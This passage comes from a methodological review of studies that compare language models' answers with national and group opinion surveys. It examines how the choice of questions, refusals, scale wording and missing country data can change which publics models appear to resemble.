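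The evidence on Africa is similarly mixed. Wang and colleagues found that, on questions about religion and social inequality, accuracy was generally lower for African respondents than for Europeans, North Americans and people in Oceania. Yet Hu and colleagues found that Afrobarometer was among the datasets on which leading models did best. The results could differ because Wang and colleagues predicted individuals' answers, while Hu and colleagues predicted the share of a population giving each answer. If Africans' answers to the chosen questions were more evenly divided, exact matches with individuals would be rarer even for a model that predicted those shares perfectly.

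### Polls with a different mix of topics

In *MindVote*, Mao, Tao and Wang argue that survey-based benchmarks in general give too much space to formal subjects such as politics, which make up only a small part of what people discuss online. They cite an estimate that entertainment accounts for 70% of the traffic on Weibo, a Chinese social network.

The benchmark uses polls that people posted on Weibo and Reddit. About 27% concern lifestyle, 23% entertainment, 22% technology, 19% social issues and 9% careers. Politics makes up only 7% and immigration 2%. The set has 3,918 polls, but half are translations, so there are 1,959 separate questions.

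Mao and colleagues gave 12 general-purpose models some background on the platform and topic and asked them to predict how the votes had split. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a similarity of 0.892, compared with 0.701 for a prediction that divided the votes evenly. On average, the models did better on social issues and lifestyle than on technology and entertainment. Testing models only on the usual survey subjects may therefore overstate how well they predict public opinion on other subjects.

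The researchers also tested three models that another team had trained on survey answers. These did worse than the general-purpose versions:

| Model | General-purpose version | Trained on survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.844 | 0.805 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.807 | 0.774 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.782 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that training on surveys makes models worse at predicting opinion elsewhere. But the survey-trained models started from base models, while the general-purpose versions had been trained to follow instructions. The test used a long prompt and required an answer in a strict format, so the lack of instruction training could explain some or all of the gap. A fairer comparison would train a copy of an instruction-following model on survey answers and compare it with the original.

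Social media polls cannot simply replace surveys, because anyone who sees a poll can vote and the voters do not represent a country. The researchers also removed polls that an automatic filter rated as toxic, partly to exclude very controversial subjects, which may be the ones on which people differ most. The polls are useful for testing whether a model can predict votes on games or travel, but they cannot show which country's opinions it resembles.

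### The same models on several surveys

A few teams have put the same models through more than one survey. Meister and colleagues used 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, another 100 from GlobalOpinionQA, and a new set of ratings in which Americans said how likely they were to read each of 235 books. They told the models which group or country to imitate. These are the errors when the models wrote out percentages, so lower is better:

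| Model | OpinionQA and books | GlobalOpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.204 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.219 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.225 | 0.281 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.235 | 0.293 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.259 | 0.356 |

GPT-4 and Opus swapped places, and the other three kept their order. The gap between the top two was larger than the reported margins of error in both columns, so the swap is probably real. But the first column covers American groups and the second covers countries. Opus may have been more accurate about foreign publics, whatever the questions were.

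All five models had larger errors on GlobalOpinionQA than on the American questions, but this does not mean they did worse there, because people's answers were further from an even spread across the options, which left more room for error. An even spread had an error of 0.486 on GlobalOpinionQA and, judging from the published averages, about 0.30 on the American questions. GPT-4's error was about 43% lower than that of an even spread on GlobalOpinionQA, but only 32% lower on the American questions.

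A much larger reversal appears in a study with three surveys. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, took 38 questions from OpinionQA, 40 from the World Values Survey and 14 from the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey about science and health. They used the same prompts and the Wasserstein measure for all three. Without naming a group in the prompt, they obtained these similarities:

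| Model | Wellcome | OpinionQA | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.893 | 0.917 | 0.752 |
| Mistral Large | 0.894 | 0.850 | 0.728 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.882 | 0.884 | 0.740 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.848 | 0.868 | 0.646 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.598 | 0.654 | 0.866 |

OLMo 2, by far the smallest model whose size is public, ranked first on the World Values Survey and last on the other two surveys. When the researchers asked for single answers and counted them, it still ranked first on the World Values Survey but was no longer last on the other two.

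This is close to a clean test, but it uses very few questions. Kambhatla and colleagues were mainly studying how to correct models' percentages with real survey data. They used 90% of the questions to develop the correction and reported scores on the remaining 10%, which is about four questions each from OpinionQA and the World Values Survey and one or two from Wellcome. Some of the smaller models also did not give usable answers to every question. A couple of unusual questions could have produced the whole reversal. The result shows how much a ranking can change with a small sample of questions, but it is weak evidence about the surveys as a whole.

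Both studies rank models by how well they match people, but they do not show whether one model would resemble different countries on different surveys. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering that question. It compares six models built for Indian users and six global ones with India and the United States, using both the ten-item cultural map based on the World Values Survey and 94 GlobalOpinionQA items on which Indians and Americans gave clearly different answers.

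For each GlobalOpinionQA item, they subtracted each model's similarity to the United States from its similarity to India, then divided by the largest difference possible on that item. Suppose the two publics' similarity to each other is 0.5, and a model's similarity is 0.6 to India and 0.7 to the United States. The difference is −0.1 and the largest possible is 0.5, so the model leans 20% of the way towards the United States.

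Every global model that could be tested this way leaned towards the United States, as did three of the Indian models. The other three Indian models were roughly neutral. The lean is unlikely to come from models spreading their answers evenly across the options. When asked whether military rule would be good for the country, 63% of Americans chose "very bad", while Indians' answers were spread over all the options. Random answers would therefore look Indian, but the Indian model Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%.

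Sarvam-M is also the best example of a possible source effect. It was the closest of the Indian models to India on the cultural map, but on the GlobalOpinionQA items it leaned 22% towards the United States, while three other Indian models did not lean clearly either way. On both sources, it was further from the Indian side than Mistral 3.1, the global model its developers had built it from, so its extra training had not brought it closer to Indians on either. The two sources also used different prompts and measures, so the survey items may not be responsible for the change in the order of the Indian models.

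Hu and colleagues made the widest comparison, using one scoring rule across 20 datasets. The leading models mostly had the same strengths and weaknesses. They predicted answers to opinion surveys fairly well, did worse on gambles and moral dilemmas, and on questions about conspiracy theories or manipulating other people were often worse than a prediction that spread answers evenly across the options. Larger models generally scored higher. Four of the models also appear in the study of social media polls. Although the two studies used different questions, prompts and measures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first of the four in both and Qwen 2.5 32B last, with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost tied between them.

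### Which findings recur

The most common finding is that models resemble Western publics more than others. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) lists several studies with this result, but also describes an exception. Masoud and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a questionnaire from the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who compared national cultures on a few broad dimensions. GPT-4's answers matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

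This could be a source effect, but the questionnaire is poorly suited to showing one. Hofstede and Michael Minkov, who wrote its manual, warn researchers not to compare new scores with the published national ones. They consider scores comparable only between samples that match on everything except nationality. A language model has no age, job or education to match, so its closeness to China on this scale is hard to interpret.

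| Finding | Where it appears | Where it does not appear, or is untestable |
|---|---|---|
| Models are closer to Western or richer publics | World Values Survey, GlobalOpinionQA, European Social Survey (within Europe) | Hofstede's questionnaire; Pew's Asian surveys include no Western public |
| Models built for India are no closer to Indians than global models are | Cultural map, GlobalOpinionQA | Surveys without India |
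| Models match religious people, or opinions on religion, poorly | European Social Survey, Pew's Asian surveys, five surveys combined | International Social Survey Programme, where religion brought the largest gain over guessing |
| Models predict Africans' answers less well | International Social Survey Programme | Afrobarometer, among the best-predicted datasets |
| Larger models predict answers better | 20 datasets combined | World Values Survey items in the three-survey test |
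| One particular model is the best match | No consistent winner | GPT-4 led on the American questions, Claude 3 Opus on GlobalOpinionQA |

The first row has the most support, though its three sources are less independent than they look. GlobalOpinionQA takes some of its items from the World Values Survey, so a model whose answers lean Western on one is more likely to lean Western on the other. The European Social Survey is separate, but its evidence covers only differences within Europe. The models' answers are closer to Swedes' answers than to Bulgarians', which could reflect a worldwide lean towards the West or towards rich or secular countries anywhere. Including Japan or South Korea in the same comparison would help separate these explanations.

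## Which questions are removed or rewritten

Researchers rarely give a model every question in a survey. They first filter the questions, dropping some and rewording others. Four kinds of filter are common.

A format filter removes or rewrites questions that make sense only within the original interview, such as a follow-up to an earlier answer. A suitability filter removes questions that researchers think a machine cannot sensibly answer. A disagreement filter keeps the questions on which groups or countries differ most. An answerability filter removes questions that a model refuses to answer or answers in a way researchers cannot score. Only the answerability filter depends on how the models behave, so adding one model to a study can change the questions used to score all the others.

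### Questions that depend on the interview

People answer survey questions in order, but researchers usually give a model one question at a time. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited Pew's questions for OpinionQA, though they tried to change as little as possible. They left out questions whose wording depended on an earlier answer, such as one that repeats the respondent's answer and asks for the reason. When a question only referred to an earlier one, they rewrote it to stand alone. They also turned each entry in a list into a full question and fixed odd symbols and words in capital letters.

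These edits are easy to defend, because a person could not answer the deleted questions in isolation either. But they probably have a small drawback. Questions about people's reasons are often follow-ups, so OpinionQA is likely to cover what Americans think better than why they think it.

Some surveys test several wordings of the same question, and researchers have to decide how to count them. The European Social Survey asked three questions about reducing climate change in three wordings each, and each respondent saw only some of the nine wordings. Wightman and colleagues combined the wordings of each question and counted them as one, so the climate questions made up 3 of 47 questions, or 6%. If they had counted each wording separately, the climate questions would have made up 9 of 53, or 17%.

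Rewriting a question can distort findings more than dropping it. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey using descriptions of real respondents from 30 countries. For each question, Wang correlated the countries' real average answers with the model's averages. A correlation near 1 means the model ranked the countries correctly, and a negative one means it tended to rank them backwards.

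Survey respondents had seen a card with the answers in words, but Wang's prompts shortened the wording of 39 of the 42 questions and gave only a range of numbers, such as 1 to 5. Qwen's correlation was −0.82 on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On that question's scale, 1 means strong agreement, but the model seems to have treated high numbers as agreement. Ten of the 13 questions with reversed scales like this had negative correlations.

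Wang then repeated 22 of the questions with both ends of each scale labeled in words. Qwen's median correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.65, so the missing labels had made the model look much less informed about these countries than it was.

### Questions that seem wrong for a machine

In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) used 94 of the 259 core questions in wave 7 of the World Values Survey. They dropped questions about happiness, well-being and trust in neighbours because the answers depend on personal experience and reveal less about the values a country's citizens share. They also dropped tests of factual knowledge, such as naming members of the UN Security Council. The researchers removed 5 more questions that referred to the direction in which a language is written, and 17 that were missing from at least one country's results. These last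 two reasons account for 22 of the 165 questions removed, so they dropped most of the 165 because they judged them unsuitable for a model.

Whether a question suits a model depends partly on the prompt. Under default prompting, a question about happiness is about a life the model does not have. Kazemi and colleagues used country prompting, which makes the same question about people in the country named in the prompt, so the model's estimate can be right or wrong. In Wang's main test, the subjects on which the model ranked countries most accurately included happiness, life satisfaction and trust in institutions. Dropping questions about happiness and life satisfaction may therefore remove some that models handle well.

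OpinionQA keeps many questions about respondents' own lives. One asks how many of the guns in the respondent's home are loaded, and another asks how far the respondent trusts a spouse or partner to handle money responsibly. A model under default prompting has no home or spouse, so if its answers to these questions resemble those of Republicans or older people, that is not evidence of shared opinions.

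Other researchers dropped questions for technical reasons. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, studied early models that filled in a missing word in a sentence. They rewrote World Values Survey questions as sentences with a gap, such as "Religion is ___ to me", and compared how likely the models were to fill the gap with "important" or "unimportant". They used 238 questions from 11 of the survey's 13 topics. They dropped the other two topics because those questions were hard to rewrite this way without losing information. These were economic values and the post-materialist index, in which people choose between national goals such as keeping order and giving citizens more say.

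*Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2025) used 237 of these sentences with newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It still left out the two topics, although the original reason for doing so no longer applied, since these models can answer ordinary multiple-choice questions. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions from all 13 topics, including those two.

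The rewritten questions also lose information about how strongly people hold their views. For a scale from 1 to 10, Choenni and Shutova counted 1 to 5 as disagreement and 6 to 10 as agreement, and they took the majority answer as the country's answer. Here are three invented countries:

| | Answers | Average | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | All choose 1 | 1.00 | Disagree |
| Country B | 55% choose 5, 45% choose 6 | 5.45 | Disagree |
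| Country C | 45% choose 5, 55% choose 6 | 5.55 | Agree |

B is almost identical to C and far from A, but it counts as the same as A and the opposite of C. A model that always answers "disagree" would match A and B perfectly and C not at all.

### How far selections from one survey differ

*WorldValuesBench* (2024), a benchmark built from wave 7, counts 290 questions put to all participants. The first 259 cover values and opinions. Researchers have used very different numbers of these questions.

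Some selections are small for practical reasons. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a test set of 36 questions from WorldValuesBench to avoid the computation needed for the whole survey. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) uses 31 questions from an earlier study. These questions cover themes ranging from the importance of friends to confidence in the World Bank, are not purely factual, and leave room for different answers.

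*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) used only one survey question, which asked three models how important God was in their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each prompt described a person by country, sex, age and education. The researchers chose this question because countries differed on it more than on the others they considered, with average answers of 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. They also wanted a question that earlier studies had used and a long scale, which suits the Wasserstein distance. They rejected questions about homosexuality and abortion because models seemed more likely to refuse to answer them.

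| Study | Questions from wave 7 | Main reason for the selection |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 260, by their count | To cover all 13 topics |
| Arora and colleagues | 238 | Two topics did not fit sentences with a gap |
| Choenni and Shutova | 237 | Reused the existing sentences |
| Kazemi and colleagues | 94 | To focus on shared political, social and ethical values |
| *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* | 36 | To save computing |
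| *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* | 31 | To get varied, non-factual answers |
| Czolgowski and Iyasele | 1 | Large differences between countries, few refusals |

The question about God has a weight of about 0.4% in the largest selection and 100% in the smallest. Czolgowski and Iyasele found that no model was closest to its home country, and that the Chinese model Qwen3-4B matched Chinese people worst of all the combinations they tested. The Qwen3-4B result is good evidence about how that model portrays Chinese people's views of God, but weak evidence about how it portrays Chinese values in general, because it could misjudge religion and still be accurate about work, family or government.

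OpinionQA originally had 1,498 questions, but the version in Hu and colleagues' collection has 736. Two studies that report results on OpinionQA may therefore have few questions in common.

A researcher who already has a model's answers to all 259 questions could score each of these selections without running the model again. If the model's answers were closest to those of the same country in every selection, the choice of questions would matter little for that model.

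### Questions on which groups disagree

Suppose a model is closer to group A than to group B by 0.10 on 20 contested questions, and equally close to both on 80 others. A researcher who uses only the contested questions reports a gap of 0.10. Over all 100 questions, the gap is

(20 × 0.10 + 80 × 0) ÷ 100 = 0.02.

Here the filter makes the gap five times as large, but Group A is closer to the model with or without it.

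The effect could be about as large with real data. For their steering tests, Santurkar and colleagues picked 500 OpinionQA questions on which the groups often disagreed. On all 1,498 questions, text-davinci-002 scored 0.767 with liberals and 0.734 with people who called themselves very conservative, a gap of 0.033. If those two groups had given identical answers to the other 998 questions, the gap on the 500 would have been 0.033 × 1,498 ÷ 500, or about 0.10.

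Santurkar and colleagues used the 500 questions to steer models towards 22 groups. Most models came somewhat closer to the group in the prompt, but usually by about the same amount for every group, so models that had matched some groups better than others still did. They compared scores with and without steering on the same 500 questions, so the selection does not undermine this result. But the gaps between groups are probably larger than they would be on all of OpinionQA.

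There is a good case for using contested questions in a test like this. If Republicans and Democrats answer a question the same way, it cannot show whether a model has switched from imitating one group to imitating the other. Contested questions can also make a real gap easier to detect. Suppose the model's lead towards A varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.20. On the 20 contested questions, the average lead of 0.10 is more than twice its standard error of 0.20 ÷ √20 = 0.045. If the lead varies just as much on the other 80 questions but averages zero there, the overall lead is 0.02, which equals its standard error and could easily be chance.

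This advantage depends on the extra questions adding random variation. If the two groups answer them identically, the model's lead on each one is exactly zero. Including them then shrinks both the overall gap and its standard error to a fifth of what they would be without these questions, so filtering them out saves computing but does not make the gap easier to detect.

The main argument against the filter is that it hides common ground. In the example, a reader who sees only the 20 contested questions might conclude that the model sides with group A, even though it is equally close to both groups on four-fifths of the full set. A set picked for one comparison can also be a poor choice for another, because the questions that divide Republicans from Democrats may not divide young people from old people.

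A disagreement filter can change which group is closer to the model, within limits. On any question, the model cannot be closer to one group than to the other by more than the distance between the two groups' own answers. If the groups are no more than 0.02 apart on each of the 80 omitted questions, those questions can shift the overall gap by at most 80 × 0.02 ÷ 100 = 0.016, which is too little to cancel the 0.02 from the contested questions. If the groups are up to 0.03 apart, the shift could reach 0.024 and put B ahead. Readers can check this when researchers publish their cut-off.

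Contested questions are therefore good for testing whether a model can imitate different groups. Describing whom a model resembles in general also requires a score on the full set of questions.

Researchers sometimes also call a question contentious because people within a group give widely varied answers. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, a 2025 paper, reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, matched people worst on such questions. But varied answers within groups do not imply differences between them. If two groups both split 50/50, a model is equally close to both, whatever it answers. If one group splits 90/10 and the other 10/90, most people within each group agree, but the groups differ sharply. Selecting questions with widely varied answers therefore may not reveal which group a model resembles.

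### Questions that models do not answer

Wightman and colleagues dropped eight European Social Survey questions that at least one of their ten models never answered, so that they could compare all the models on the same questions. Most of the eight concerned controversial topics or particular institutions, and four were among the questions that survey respondents most often left unanswered. The filter was lenient, because it kept any question that every model answered at least once in 20 attempts.

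Refusals were still common. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no usable answer in about 20% of attempts, compared with about 1% for DeepSeek V4. These are average similarity scores for five of the models before and after the researchers dropped the eight questions. The second column counts all 53 wordings separately:

| Model | Wordings answered, out of 53 | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
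| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48 | 0.746 | 0.745 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 53 | 0.632 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 0.609 | 0.591 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 53 | 0.614 | 0.584 |

Removing the eight questions barely changed Claude's scores, probably because it had refused to answer most of them and refusals were already excluded from its average. DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Medium had answered all eight, and their scores fell by 0.024 and 0.030. GPT-5.2 moved ahead of Mistral Medium, but the six highest-scoring models kept their order, so the ranking changed only near the bottom. Using the same questions for every model makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out some of the most controversial subjects.

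An answerability filter can reverse a result when the model refuses mainly on subjects where its answers lean one way. Suppose two models would give exactly the same answers to 100 questions. The first answers all of them, but the second refuses 30 of the 40 questions about religion and sexuality:

| | Number of questions | Similarity to group A | Similarity to group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy and government | 60 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
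| Religion and sexuality | 40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| First model, all questions | 100 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Second model, questions answered | 70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The first model appears closer to B and the second closer to A, although they differ only in which questions they refuse. Adding more questions would not correct this if the second model kept refusing in the same pattern.

A question can be lost because models refuse to answer it, but also because they reply with numbers outside the scale or with text that contains no answer. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), every model version tested gave invalid replies more than 10% of the time on World Values Survey questions with numeric answer options. The models failed to answer more often than survey respondents did. A rule that keeps only questions with few invalid replies could therefore remove numeric-scale questions in particular, along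 with whatever subjects the survey uses them to measure.

In one condition of Wang's study, Llama was given a description of a person and asked how that person would respond. Only 77% of its replies were usable. About 14% gave a number outside the scale, and about 9% contained no number. Some replies consisted of computer code, and others listed the whole scale without choosing a point on it.

Across all 42 questions, the median correlation between the countries' real averages and Llama's was 0.17. When Wang kept only the 19 questions with more than 80% usable answers, the median fell to zero. The questions with many unusable answers were those with long scales, on which the models otherwise ranked countries best. All the questions about trust in institutions, happiness and life satisfaction used a scale from 0 to 10, so the filter removed much of what the model was likely to get right. The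 shorter scales that remained included the reversed ones, where models tend to get the direction wrong. The fall to zero therefore doesn't show that Llama had no information about the countries.

Other results from the study also suggest the zero is misleading. When the prompt told Llama to answer as the person, almost every reply was usable and the median correlation was 0.35. Qwen's median was 0.44 with either kind of prompt. The 0.17 is not reliable either, because it includes questions with many missing answers. Wang draws no conclusions from this condition.

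Wang also tried to recover the lost answers with four other rules for finding a number in the reply, such as taking the last number instead of the first. None changed the median by more than 0.013. Changing the prompt worked far better, since the same model gave almost no unusable replies when it had to answer as the person. Wang recommends reporting any remaining missing replies by question and country. An overall rate of 77% does not show that the missing answers were concentrated on the long scales.

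## Questions that some countries were never asked

Data can be missing because models refuse to answer, but also because no international survey puts every question to every country. In wave 7 of the World Values Survey, interviewers in Egypt did not ask whether homosexuality can be justified, and interviewers in China did not ask about confidence in the United Nations. A model's scores for Egypt and China are therefore averages over different sets of questions, and comparing them can mislead even if both are calculated correctly.

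### Why surveys have gaps

Some gaps depend on when a country was surveyed. Pew repeats certain questions every year. For example, Pew Research Center (2016) lists how satisfied Chinese people were with the way things were going in their country for each spring from 2012 to 2016. Pew asks other questions only while they are topical. The copy of GlobalOpinionQA on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, includes a question about whether President Obama would take other countries' interests into account. A country that joined Pew's surveys after Obama left office has no answers to that question.

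The list of countries surveyed also changes. Pew Research Center (2022) explains that the pandemic made face-to-face interviews difficult, so it focused on advanced economies and had not been able to return to some other countries since 2019. Questions that Pew introduced in those years will mostly have answers from richer countries.

Pew Research Center (2023) says that non-Chinese organisations, including Pew itself, are not allowed to conduct surveys in China. Its last survey of the Chinese public appears to be from spring 2016 (Pew Research Center, 2016), so any Chinese answers to Pew items in GlobalOpinionQA are more than ten years old. In spring 2026, Pew asked people in 36 countries whether the Chinese government respects the personal freedoms of its people. Unless China has lifted the ban since 2023, people in China were not among those asked.

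The World Values Survey does reach China, but its national teams leave out some of the 259 core questions. The IHSN Survey Catalog, a public archive of survey documentation, lists the variables in each country's data file. China's file lacks 37 of the core questions. Egypt's file also lacks 37, but they are mostly different ones:

| Subject | In China's file | In Egypt's file |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the army, police, courts, government and elections | Yes | No |
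| Confidence in the United Nations, NATO and the World Bank | No | Yes |
| How often votes are counted fairly and voters are bribed | No | Yes |
| Robberies and drug sales in the neighbourhood | No | Yes |
| Whether homosexuality, prostitution and sex before marriage can be justified | Yes | No |
| Whether the government may monitor emails and film public places | Yes | No |
| Which kinds of officials are corrupt | Yes | No |
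| Whether army rule is a good political system | Yes | No |
| The respondent's own position from left to right | No | No |

Only six questions are missing from both files. If each country had dropped 37 of the 259 questions at random, about five would have been missing from both (37 × 37 ÷ 259 = 5.3), so knowing which questions one of these countries omits barely helps predict which ones the other omits.

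The catalogue gives no reasons for the omissions. Political sensitivity is the obvious explanation for many of them, such as confidence in the army in Egypt or the fairness of elections in China, but the pattern is not consistent. Egyptian interviewers asked how often votes are counted fairly, but not how much confidence people have in elections. They asked how important God is in people's lives, but not whether people believe in God. A country's laws don't fully explain the omissions either, since Iran's file includes the question on homosexuality that Egypt's lacks, although homosexual acts are a crime in Iran. Other countries have gaps too. Kazemi and colleagues found 18 questions missing in China and dropped 17 others that at least one country lacked.

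Researchers have to distinguish a question that interviewers left out from one that people declined to answer. In its combined file for 1981 to 2008, the World Values Survey (2013) uses the code −4 for "not asked in survey", −2 for "no answer" and −1 for "don't know". If some respondents in a country are coded −1 or −2, researchers can still calculate an answer distribution from everyone else, but they can't if the whole country is coded −4. In the Iranian data, the lowest code for the question about homosexuality is −2, which indicates that interviewers asked the whole sample and that some people gave no answer.

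### How gaps distort an average

Durmus and colleagues define a country's answer distribution only for questions that at least one person in that country answered, but their formula averages the similarities over all n questions. If nobody in a country answered a question, the corresponding term in that country's average is undefined. Neither the formula nor the released dataset, which contains the countries' answers but not the averaging step, shows how such terms were handled.

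There are two simple ways to score a country that wasn't asked every question. One is to average over the questions it was asked. The other is to count each missing question as a similarity of 0, but this would produce absurdly low scores. A country that appears only in the World Values Survey was asked at most 353 of the 2,556 questions, so its score could not exceed 353 ÷ 2,556 ≈ 0.14 even if the model matched its people perfectly. Durmus and colleagues probably averaged over the available questions, in which case different countries' scores are based on different questions.

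An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Interviewers in country X asked four questions, and interviewers in country Y asked only the first two:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Mean of available items | Mean of shared items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Country Y | 0.85 | 0.75 | – | – | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The model is closer to X than to Y on both of the questions that the two countries share. It seems much closer to Y on the available items only because Y has no answers to the two questions on which the model matched X poorly.

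GlobalOpinionQA's two sources could produce the same distortion on a large scale. Suppose people in two countries would answer every question identically, and a model's similarity to them is 0.70 on Pew items and 0.60 on World Values Survey items. If both organisations asked all their questions in the first country, its score is 0.86 × 0.70 + 0.14 × 0.60 = 0.69. If only the World Values Survey covered the second, its score is 0.60. A map of the results would show a clear difference between the two countries even though their people hold the same opinions.

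Some rows in the dataset on Hugging Face are labeled "China (Non-national sample)", meaning the sample did not represent the whole country. Pew has left some countries' earlier results out of its own trend tables because the sample design or the population covered was different, according to Pew Research Center's *Spring 2017 Survey* (2017). A program that reads "China" and "China (Non-national sample)" as two countries would split the Chinese answers into two incomplete sets. The count of 138 countries in the data probably includes some countries under two names, since Pew Research Center had surveyed a little over 60 countries in 20 years and wave 7 covers 66, many of them the same ones.

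### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to average each country's score over only the questions that every country was asked. The result is easy to understand, and the ranking cannot depend on which countries were not asked the hard questions.

The cost is that the set shrinks as countries are added. China and Egypt each have 222 of the 259 core questions, but they share only 191. If ten countries each lacked 37 questions at random, about 55 would remain:

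259 × (222 ÷ 259)¹⁰ ≈ 55.

Real question sets may shrink more slowly, because some countries omit fewer questions and some omissions overlap. But one country that omitted many questions can remove dozens of them from every other country's score.

Survey organisations face the same choice between more countries and more questions when they combine their data. The European Values Study, a sister project of the World Values Survey, covers much of Europe with its own questionnaire. World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS Joint 2017 file* (2024) describes the merger of the two projects' latest rounds, which raised the number of countries and territories from 66 in the World Values Survey alone to 92 but cut the number of variables from 606 to 231. Some of these variables are technical, such as interview dates, but adding 26 countries still meant dropping most of the World Values Survey's own material.

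A pairwise comparison loses less data because it compares two countries at a time, using every question that both were asked. In the example above, X leads Y by 0.85 to 0.80. This method is best when the research question concerns two particular countries, such as whether a model is closer to China or to the United States, because questions missing from a third country's survey do not affect the result.

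It works less well for ranking many countries. With 66 countries there are 2,145 pairs, each with its own set of questions, and the results may contradict one another. Here are three invented countries, each with answers to two of three items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.80 | – | 0.70 |
| Country B | 0.70 | 0.80 | – |
| Country C | – | 0.70 | 0.80 |

A model's answers may be closer to country A's than to country B's on item 1, closer to B's than to C's on item 2, and closer to C's than to A's on item 3. Each comparison is fair, but no ranking of the three countries is consistent with all of them.

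A statistical model can use all the answers at once by including a separate term for each item:

similarity = country term + item term + error.

The item term measures how hard it is for the language model to match anyone on that question, and the country term measures how close the language model is to that country after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions asked there. In the first example, Y is 0.05 below X on both shared items. Assuming the same gap on the other two items, the statistical model estimates Y's similarities there as 0.45 and 0.35. Y's estimated mean over all four items is then 0.60, compared with 0.65 for X, so X is ahead. In the example with three countries, the method gives A, B and C equal scores, which is reasonable because their pairwise rankings form a circle.

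This method can even compare countries that share no questions. If A is 0.05 above B on the items those two share, and C is 0.02 above B on a different set, the estimate puts A 0.03 above C. The method assumes that the gap between two countries is about the same on every question, apart from random variation. Earlier evidence that models' similarity to different groups changes from topic to topic gives reason to doubt this. Suppose that Y's real similarities on the two missing items would have been 0.70 and 0.60. Its true mean would be 0.725, so Y would be closer to the model than X after all, but no calculation based on the available answers could show this.

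For a ranking of many countries, it makes sense to report results from both the common item set and the statistical model. If the results agree, the gaps probably matter little, and if they don't, the researcher can look for the questions responsible. Readers also need to know how many items each country's score is based on, which papers often leave out.

### A version of GlobalOpinionQA without gaps

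In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) kept 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions that had four-point answer scales and complete data for the same 15 countries. Three of the countries are in the Americas (the United States, Mexico and Brazil), four in Europe (Britain, France, Germany and Russia) and three in the Middle East (Turkey, Jordan and Lebanon). The others are India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Japan and Nigeria.

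The subset contains 7% of the original 2,556 items. Missing data explain only part of the reduction, because the researchers would have dropped questions with other kinds of scale anyway. The list of countries is also much shorter. It is fairly varied, with several large countries outside the West, but Brazil is the only South American country left. China is missing, so a Chinese model could not be found closest to Chinese people on these items, however well it matched them. Canada and Australia, two of the countries that Durmus and colleagues' model most resembled, are also missing, so the subset could not fully test that result.

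The subset probably also contains hardly any questions from the World Values Survey, one of the two source surveys. Durmus and colleagues used a 2022 version of the survey's wave 7 data, but GESIS dates the Indian interviews to June and July 2023, so that version should not include them. If a question needs Indian answers to qualify, requiring complete data would have removed most of the questions on family, tolerance and trust, and left mostly Pew's questions about politics and foreign countries.

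None of this greatly harms the experiment for which Khan and colleagues built the subset. The experiment tested whether trivial changes in format, such as reversing the order of the answer options, alter a model's answers by more than countries differ from one another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the format changes often had a larger effect. A model can show this instability on any reasonable set of questions, with or without Chinese answers. But the figure of 0.114 depends on which 15 countries were included. A more varied group would have produced a larger figure, and fewer of the format effects would have exceeded it.

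In the same paper, Khan and colleagues used Hofstede's questionnaire, which has results for more than 100 countries. They limited the analysis to the 65 countries with complete data on all of its cultural dimensions.

### Why a common item set can still be biased

The questions omitted in China and Egypt were clearly not a random selection, so limiting a comparison to questions asked in both countries slants the item set as well as shrinking it. The common set excludes questions about whether elections are fair, whether homosexuality can be justified and whether the government may read people's emails. Those questions are also dropped from the scores of every other country in the comparison. As a result, two countries that asked all of them and got different answers will look more alike than they are.

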